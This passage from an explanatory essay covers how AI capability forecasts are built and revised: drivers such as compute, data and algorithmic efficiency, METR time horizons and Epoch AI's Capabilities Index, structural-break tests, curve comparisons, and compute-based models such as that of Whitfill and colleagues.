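# Updating AI capability forecasts when the drivers of progress change

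## What an AI capability forecast rests on

An AI capability forecast is a statement, usually with probabilities attached, about what AI systems will be able to do at some future time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many of the leading developers have committed to choosing safety measures according to what their systems can do. Anyone who needs two years to build a safeguard therefore has to start from a forecast.

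Nearly all AI capability forecasts rest on the observation that AI systems have become more capable as their inputs have grown. A driver is an input or process whose growth causes capability to grow. The main drivers are computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms, and forecasters have recently added the work that AI systems do in AI research. When a driver changes, the old forecast no longer follows from what the forecaster believes, so the forecaster has to replace it. A forecast revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same quantity or event by the same forecaster.

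### Forecasts of a quantity and forecasts of a date

A forecast can choose a date and estimate how capable AI will be by then. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put AI models on a single capability scale and found that the best models' scores had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extrapolated that pace for three years and projected a score of roughly 4.4 in October 2028, a gain of about 1.65 units. Extrapolating the two ends of the interval in the same way gives a gain of between 1.35 and 2.0 units, a range almost symmetric around the central estimate.

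A forecast can also fix the quantity and leave the date open, by estimating the year in which AI will reach some milestone. The distribution of possible dates is then skewed to the right, with a longer tail of late dates than early ones, because the waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the pace of progress. Suppose a milestone is 1.65 units away and progress is expected to run at 0.55 units a year, so that the milestone arrives in three years. If progress is 50% faster than expected, it arrives one year earlier, and if progress is 50% slower, it arrives three years later. The date also can't fall before today, but it can be any distance in the future, and the milestone may never be reached.

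A forecast's range of dates can stretch much further after the median than before it. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, published a model forecasting the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. The late side was longer because the model capped spending and algorithmic gains, so a simulated run that missed the target before growth flattened could take decades more to reach it.

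Each kind of forecast can be converted into the other. As long as the best systems do not get worse, the probability that AI passes a threshold by the end of 2028 equals the probability that its score is above the threshold at that time. But a revision that looks small in one form can look very large in the other. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, cites a model by the forecasting group AI Futures in which changing one parameter, which sets how much growth speeds up over time, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

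### The drivers and effective compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers use training compute to adjust a model's internal parameters until it performs well, experimental compute to test ideas in trial runs, and inference compute to run the finished model for users. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats training and experimental compute separately and leaves out inference compute, because in its model training compute raises capability directly, while experimental compute raises it by improving algorithms.

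Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. More chips, better chips and longer training runs all contribute, and each has limits. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, Epoch AI estimates, and runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. Developers would reach that length around 2027 on current trends, though they could still make up for the lost growth with more chips.

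A model learns from data such as web pages, code, answers written by experts, text produced by other models, and practice tasks with automatic scoring. The quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the training compute.

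Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, though other estimates vary widely. The name is a little misleading because the measure also includes gains from better data. Comparing an old and a new model at equal performance doesn't show whether better algorithms or better data reduced the computation needed. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the measured gain and prefers the term "software progress".

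Effective compute is the physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later trains its successor with 3.6 times as much compute and algorithms that are 3.0 times as efficient. The successor's effective compute is 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8 times the original's, so matching it with the old algorithms would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After a second year at the same rates, effective compute would be 10.8 × 10.8, or about 117, times the original's.

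Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and forecasters usually work with the logarithms. In powers of ten, growth in physical compute contributes 0.56 a year and algorithms contribute 0.48, for a total of 1.03. If the yearly growth in physical compute fell from 3.6-fold to 1.8-fold, the total would fall to 0.73. Effective compute would then grow at about 70% of its former pace, assuming algorithms kept improving at the same rate. That assumption is open to dispute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

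AI-assisted research is the hardest driver to include in this calculation because, unlike a chip order, it depends on the capabilities being forecast. AI systems that write code and run experiments may speed up the search for better algorithms, and the resulting systems may speed it up further.

### Two measures of capability

Effective compute describes the inputs to an AI system. Forecasters rely mainly on the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure the system's capabilities.

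The time horizon expresses capability as a length of human work. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering and machine learning, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length, t. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, σ is the logistic function (which turns any number into one between 0 and 1), and β is the steepness of the curve. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon, h × e^(−1.39/β), was four to six times shorter. It is calculated from the same fitted curve, so it is not evidence independent of the 50%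 horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. The system usually finishes such tasks much faster. Its odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because the tasks are self-contained, the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Results also depend heavily on the field, and horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The estimates are imprecise as well. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours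 to more than twenty. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The ECI is Epoch AI's single score per model, estimated from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, which lets it compare models that took different benchmarks. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on one with a slope of 0.08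 and 72% on one with a slope of 0.21. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so a trend in the ECI is not simply the result of an assumption about either.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Because the index is a single number, a model that excels in one field can still get a low score, and developers can raise a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The index does not account for speed or price. Neither the index nor the time horizon measures how well a system works with other people over months, on goals that no program can score, and such work makes up a good part of most jobs.

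### Four kinds of change

A simple equation helps to sort the things that can change. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. On their evidence the relation is close to a power law:

log Y = a + g(log A + log C)

The coefficient g is the response: with g = 1, a doubling of effective compute doubles the horizon.

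A driver may begin to grow at a new rate. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To account for such a change, the forecaster alters the future path of C and keeps the same equation. Whitfill and colleagues did this with OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Their forecast for the arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. Part of the delay comes from their assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone, so slower compute growth also slows A. The delay would be shorter if algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

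The same driver may also start to yield more or less capability. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one, the LSTM. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A higher value of A could account for an advantage that was the same at every scale, but an advantage that grows with scale makes the line steeper. That requires a new coefficient, which changes how much capability every later addition of compute yields. These experiments were tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the advantage keeps growing up to the scale of modern training runs. Coefficients are hard to estimate even without such a change. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, tenfold more training compute adds 0.46 units judging by Meta's LLaMA 2 models and 0.28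 judging by its LLaMA 3.1 models.

Sometimes a new driver of progress appears, as in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem at length before answering. The best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made just before the release would have underestimated progress over the following year. They think reasoning models are the likely cause, although they estimate that progress sped up some months before the release. The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency do not fully capture gains from this later stage of training, so a forecaster who relied on them would have had no input to raise. A new driver like this needs its own term in the equation. Whitfill and colleagues sketch an example in an appendix,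 where they add research labour to experimental compute as a source of better algorithms. Their main model has no such term and so, as they acknowledge, cannot represent a runaway in which AI systems improve their own software.

The fourth possibility is that the measure changes while the world stays the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Some weeks later, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered some of them by 20%, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. The AI systems themselves had not changed on either occasion. Part of the difference between an old estimate for GPT-4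 and a new one for GPT-5 comes from the change in measurement, so a forecaster should recompute the old values of Y on the new basis and refit the equation before comparing the new forecast with the old.

These changes can be impossible to tell apart on a chart, since each may appear as a few recent points above the old line, but they imply different futures. Faster growth in spending can continue only while there is money to fund it, whereas a steeper response to spending persists even if spending returns to its old path.

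### Five approaches to revision

Some forecasters extrapolate a curve fitted to past scores and refit it when new scores depart from it. Others model the drivers of progress, projecting compute, data and algorithms separately and rerunning the model when an input changes. Judgmental forecasters weigh all kinds of evidence and decide for themselves how much to change their probabilities. The other two approaches come from weather and climate science. Weather services issue seasonal outlooks on a fixed schedule, and each outlook replaces the last even if little has happened since. Climate scientists publish conditional projections of what will happen if emissions follow a given path, without estimating how likely that path is.

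These approaches differ on how strongly capability responds to each driver, what a revised capability forecast implies for risk estimates, and how to judge a forecaster whose record dates from before conditions changed.

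## Extrapolating measured capability and refitting when the trend changes

A forecaster who extrapolates measured capability plots the scores of past AI systems against their release dates, fits a curve and extends it. This method does not use figures for compute, data or algorithms.

### The case for using results alone

Developers publish their models' scores but rarely disclose training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from hints. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that tenfold range is equivalent to about 17 months of growth. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI based its estimate on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Capability scores are more precise. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval for OpenAI's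 o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5 on the ECI, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace.

Outsiders also can't tell how much each driver contributed, because a developer usually changes the size of the training run, the data and the algorithms at the same time. Extrapolating measured capability doesn't require that breakdown. In the equation log Y = a + g(log A + log C), log Y follows a straight line whenever the growth rates of A and C add up to a constant. If compute growth slows and algorithmic progress speeds up by the same amount, a forecaster who tracks only compute will wrongly predict a slowdown, while the line through the scores remains correct.

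A trend in measured capability includes the effects of drivers that nobody has thought to model. If AI assistants had already sped up research by the summer of 2026, for example, the scores up to then reflect the speedup. Extrapolation also involves fewer choices than estimating how fast each input will grow and how capability will respond to it, so forecasters have less room to steer the result towards an answer they favour.

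Extrapolating measured capability assumes that the combined effect of the drivers will continue. Ho and colleagues warn that their own three-year extrapolation makes this assumption and does not account for anything that might slow the trend. If chips run short or someone invents a better training method, the forecast won't reflect the change until the next models are scored.

### Fitting the line and choosing the window

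Time horizons have risen from about two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to many hours. Forecasters therefore fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log₂ h = a + bt

Here t is the release date in days and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. The usual method, least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Without the logarithm, a few recent models with very long horizons would determine the fit. The ECI needs no logarithm because its best scores already rise in roughly straight lines. METR and Epoch AI usually include only models that set a record on release.

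The time needed to get from a horizon h₀ to a longer one h₁ is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(h₁/h₀). From 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the distance is log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on the window, meaning the period from which the forecaster takes the scores. In January 2026 METR gave doubling times for three windows:

| Window | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
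|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 days |
| Models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 443 days |
| Models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days |

The method and the measurements are the same in each row, yet the shortest and longest answers are a year apart.

A long window gives a biased slope if the pace changed partway through. Suppose that releases come at even intervals, that the pace changes from b₁ to b₂ without a jump, and that a fraction u of the window lies after the change. Least squares then gives a slope of

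b₁ + (3u² − 2u³)(b₂ − b₁)

With three years of old data and one of new, u is 0.25 and the bracketed term containing it is 0.16. If an index's growth had risen from 8 points a year to 15, the forecaster would estimate 9.1 points a year. If the forecaster kept all the old scores, it would take three years of new ones for the estimate to reach 11.5, halfway between the old and new rates.

A short window avoids this bias but makes the slope estimate noisier. For evenly spaced releases, the standard error of the slope is roughly s√(12/(rL³)), where s is the typical scatter of scores around the line, r is the number of record-setting models a year and L is the length of the window in years. Halving the window therefore nearly triples the standard error. Since September 2024, about 7.5 reasoning models a year have set ECI records, with a scatter of about 1.2 points. The standard error is then about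 4 points a year for a six-month window and 1.5 for a one-year window.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that the best estimation window can include data from before the change. Some older observations add a little bias but can reduce the error from noise by more than the bias increases it. The ideal window length depends on the size and date of the change, which the forecaster also has to estimate, so Pesaran and Timmermann also considered averaging forecasts from several windows. Someone who gave METR's three windows weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the most recent, would expect the climb to 167 hours to take about 416 days. As new scores came in, the forecaster would shift weight toward the window whose trend line fit them best, and the forecast would change gradually.

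The years around GPT-4 show how much a single model can change a fitted trend. Five models set ECI records between March 2023 and the summer of 2024. A line through all five, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, rises by 2.3 points a year. GPT-4, the earliest, had a very high score for its date, and leaving it out raises the slope to 11.5 points a year, though the remaining four models span less than four months. Extended to August 2025, the two lines reach 131 and 143. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150.

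### Detecting a break

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a series, or in the causes behind it, as opposed to noise around an unchanged trend. To look for one, analysts fit both a single line and a broken line and ask whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. A common test is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the fit's squared errors, and k is the number of parameters. A broken line never fits worse than a straight one, so the second term penalizes extra parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferable.

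Epoch AI applied the test to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, required the two segments to meet, and found the best fit at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The bend needs two extra parameters, which add 5.7 to the BIC with 17 points, but it reduced the squared error by about two-fifths, so the BIC still fell from 50.4 to 47.0. If the straight and bent lines seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now nearly six to one in favour of the bent line.

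This evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. When Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times, the single line had the better BIC in about a fifth of the samples. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Searching thousands of dates also makes false alarms more likely, because a random fluctuation near any of them can look like a break. The BIC penalizes this search only lightly, since it counts the date as a single parameter. Running the test on many benchmarks will probably produce a few breaks that are not real.

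A real break takes time to detect. Two months after the slope rises by 7.2 points a year, the new line is only 1.2 points above the old one, which is within the ordinary scatter. After six months the gap is 3.6 points, but the forecaster may have only four new records, which give an estimate of the new slope with a standard error of about 4 points a year. The change becomes reasonably clear after about a year. Tests for growing forecast errors have a similar delay. Epoch AI's analysis used data that ended 20 months after the break it found.

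The April date fits poorly with the common view that reasoning models caused the acceleration, because OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval. The requirement that the two segments meet may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI's later fit gives reasoning models a separate line, which was 4.7 points above the line for other models in September 2024 and more than twice as steep. If extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that allows a bend but not a jump could therefore date the change months too early, even if all of it happened in September. Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons and dated it to October 2024, which fits better with reasoning models as the cause.

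### Comparing eight curves

Capability may also accelerate smoothly, without a bend at any particular date. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint and that real ones might be more continuous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight curves:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of future progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
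| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for others | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a bend if the BIC favours it | Constant after the bend |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Increases, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Increases by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Increases as a power of time |
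| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Increases by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted them to four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the hardest level of MATH, an older test. The fourth was a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

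Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added the next observation and repeated the process. This expanding-window validation penalises curves that fit well only in hindsight. For the ECI, the earliest forecasts used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, because the series were too short for a longer test. It also removed observations to see whether the ranking changed, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

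The result can also depend on how releases are counted. If developers start releasing models more often, progress may look faster on a chart of records even if capability is rising no faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One filled in the days between records by interpolation, and another used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

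Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had accelerated relative to a single trend line from 2023 onwards. Splitting the trend between reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on all three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is shorthand for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers were also relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and scored results, and using more compute to run their models.

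Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Six months is too short to tell the curves apart. If one forecaster expects the ECI to rise by 14 points a year and another expects that pace to increase by 20% annually, their predictions differ by 0.3 points after six months, which is well within the scatter, but by 14 points after three years. The validation therefore helps a forecaster predict the next few releases but offers little guidance for 2029.

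The best forecast came from fitting a separate line to reasoning models. This also requires knowing which models are reasoning models, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Nobody could have fitted that line before September 2024.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's format may explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real break could have gone undetected.

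The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### Did the tests cause the acceleration?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both show faster progress since 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A flaw in how both measures treat reasoning tasks could make progress appear to accelerate on both.

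The tests were changing at about the same time as the models. Since 2024, benchmark designers have introduced many harder tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. As an index adds more of these tests, it gives more weight to what the newest models do best. Steady progress across a fixed range of abilities could then look like acceleration.

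Something similar could happen within METR's task suite even if the tasks stayed the same. The shortest tasks are single software actions, and the longer ones are projects with many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by five percentage points on one-step tasks, but from 35% to 60% on ten-step tasks. Once models have mastered the short tasks, the same improvement per step has a larger effect on their scores. METR fits one curve across tasks of all lengths, so the estimated horizon may start to grow faster at that point.

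The ECI is partly protected against this. Its formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so a test that distinguishes more sharply between models doesn't automatically stretch the scale. But this protection depends on every benchmark following the same S-shaped curve, and it doesn't help if the new tests measure a different mix of skills.

Every model takes the same benchmark in WeirdML V2, so its trend isn't affected by a changing mixture of tests. The lack of acceleration there could mean that new tests caused the acceleration seen elsewhere, or equally that developers trained their models on other kinds of task. The mathematics index can't distinguish between these explanations, because most of its benchmarks date from 2024 or later. A better test would be a fixed set of tasks outside programming and mathematics, hard enough to challenge current models but easy enough that some models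 from 2023 score above zero.

Someone predicting next year's ECI can reasonably use the steeper line, because the index will contain much the same kinds of tests. Someone predicting how well AI will manage a legal case or a construction project has less reason to assume that the pace of progress doubled in 2024.

### When the measure is revised

METR's January 2026 update lowered its time-horizon estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. Growth from 16 to 167 hours would take 558 days at the former doubling time of 165 days, but 443 days at the new rate, so the change in measurement alone made the forecast date almost four months earlier.

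METR's correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect, lowering some recent horizons by 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so even if the slope stays the same, it delays the projected date of a fixed milestone by 29 days at the fastest of METR's three rates and by 63 days at the slowest. The published horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.8 hours to 5.3 under the new task suite, and METR's data file later gave about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that drew on the file in October 2026.

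The best systems have also outgrown the tasks, and estimates were already very uncertain just below METR's 16-hour limit. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, slightly more than the distance from 16 to 167 hours. If a forecaster records later models as having horizons of exactly 16 hours, the trend will appear to flatten, but leaving those models out hides any change in pace.

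The 80% horizon has more room to grow, since it was only about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, but it can give a different growth rate. In the 73 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every 57 days, and the 80% horizon at one every 142 days. A forecaster should choose the success rate that matters for the decision before checking which one gives the more striking trend. As of 6 October 2026, METR's page listed no update since 8 May.

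Benchmarks within the ECI reach their limits in the same way. The uncertainty that a benchmark score leaves about a model's capability is roughly the noise in the score divided by αp(1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the expected score. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and less than 0.05 at 95%, so the same noise causes about five times as much uncertainty at 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows, in a simplified example with the hardest tier of FrontierMath, that a score of 50% determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4.

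On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced that it was moving the ECI to a Bayesian model. According to the summary on its *Publications* page, the aims were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. Ho and colleagues had used least squares to find the single best-fitting set of capabilities and difficulties. The new method starts from broad prior assumptions and uses the data to calculate a range of plausible values for each one, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The expected scatter of a score is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ is that benchmark's noise at μ = 0.5. AI models now need at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes provide little information about capability.

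The Bayesian version of the index keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the estimated gap between them. If new data reduce that gap, all other gaps grow in points, and so does the measured yearly trend. Trends from different editions of the index are therefore not directly comparable. Even routine updates can change the order of models with close scores. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025 and slightly behind it in the September 2026 edition. The estimate of 14 points a year comes from that September edition, so a forecaster should refit the trend on the new scores before judging whether a later model is above or below it.

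### Deciding whether a new score signals a break

A new score is easier to judge if the forecaster has stated beforehand what would count as surprising. Epoch AI's September 2026 fit gives a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For 12 November 2026, the trend line is at 168.0 and the interval runs from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the benchmark data and adding the usual scatter of models around the line.

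The interval accounts for errors in the scores and the slope, but not for a change in the trend. The same method applied to non-reasoning models gives an interval of 129.0 to 139.2 for mid-December 2024. OpenAI released o1 that week, and it scored 142.7. One detected break in four years of data is not enough to estimate how often breaks occur, but it justifies a forecast wider than the published interval.

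Scores inside the interval can also look like a change of trend. On 1 September 2026, the record was still the score Claude Fable 5 set in June, which was nearly three points below the trend line. That gap was within the interval, and the record always stays flat between releases. By 17 November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Epoch AI.

Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in the spring of 2026, represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Outsiders converted its score to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, which was roughly on trend. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version includes more agentic coding tasks and that advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He advised waiting for the next one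 or two major releases. Claude Fable 5 scored only half a point above the fitted line on Epoch AI's index, which gives no sign of a second break there.

Todd considered four explanations for the apparent jump. It could have been a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up after falling behind its competitors. Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. The model could have learned general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He thought a fluke or a large increase in compute was most likely. A single large increase in compute brings some future progress forward, after which the trend should return to its former pace, whereas a lasting gain in research productivity would keep the trend steeper. One score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it might take scores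 from several more releases. Todd discounted the research explanation without waiting for those releases, by estimating how much AI had raised researchers' output and how much that would speed up overall progress.

The commentary *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold a year before 2024. It forecasts that this growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

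## Modelling compute, data and algorithms, and rerunning the model

The forecast of that slowdown is based on reasoning about spending on reinforcement learning, which developers can multiply quickly only while it is a small part of the total. Past scores show no sign of the slowdown. A forecaster who models the drivers of progress writes this kind of reasoning as equations.

The main advantage of modelling compute, data and algorithms is early warning. Whitfill and colleagues could build OpenAI's projected compute slowdown into their forecast in 2025, about three years before it was due to begin. Someone who refits a line to scores would have to wait for the slowdown to affect released models.

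A model of the drivers can also forecast capability for compute paths that nobody has yet observed. OpenAI's research compute grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025, so its record can't show what would happen to capability if that growth stopped. A forecaster who expects a chip shortage or a legal cap can enter the new path into the model and recalculate, whereas one who extrapolates scores can only adjust the trend line by judgment. Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool that does this recalculation for any path of compute or spending.

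A written-out model also makes disagreements easier to locate, because readers can replace any number they dispute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced a model discussed below, makes this argument but concedes that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

### A requirement and a path towards it

Most of these models estimate the effective compute that developers would need to reach some milestone, then project how effective compute will grow. The forecast date is when projected effective compute reaches the estimated requirement. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the requirement moves the date by about three years.

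Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, projected the growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and arrived at a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model used the same kind of requirement but let AI contribute to research before the requirement was met. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to get from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each newly automated task adds to research effort, which improves software and brings the automation of the next task closer. Davidson's original settings gave 2040, though later data on compute and algorithms bring the date forward.

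### Deriving the growth of the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues' model is simple enough to derive in full. It uses time horizon Y, training compute C, algorithmic efficiency A and experimental compute E.

It starts by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective training compute:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

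growth of Y = g × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here g is again the response to effective compute, though at this stage it might still vary with A and C.

The next assumption concerns how algorithms improve:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant k sets the scale, λ measures how much extra progress comes from more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate of k × E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute stopped growing, A would continue to rise, the fraction would shrink and progress would slow down. For progress to stay steady, E^λ must grow as fast as A^β, which means that

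growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Algorithmic progress tends towards this rate. If algorithms improve more slowly, the fraction rises and speeds them up, and the reverse happens if they improve faster. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap closes within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been, so they ignore the adjustment period.

They then assume that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

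growth of Y = g × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The last step uses the historical record from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, g must have been constant too, which requires F to be a power law. If F keeps that form, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

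Whitfill and colleagues estimate g at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI from earlier work, so the multiplier is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or 0.89. If research compute grows fivefold a year, the horizon grows 4.2-fold and doubles every 5.8 months. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, compute grows by a factor of √5, or 2.2, a year and the horizon doubles every 11.7 months.

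### The test and the projected delays

The derivation implies that if algorithms stay the same, a plot of log horizon against log compute will be a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with nearly identical methods. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, although less carefully than METR usually does.

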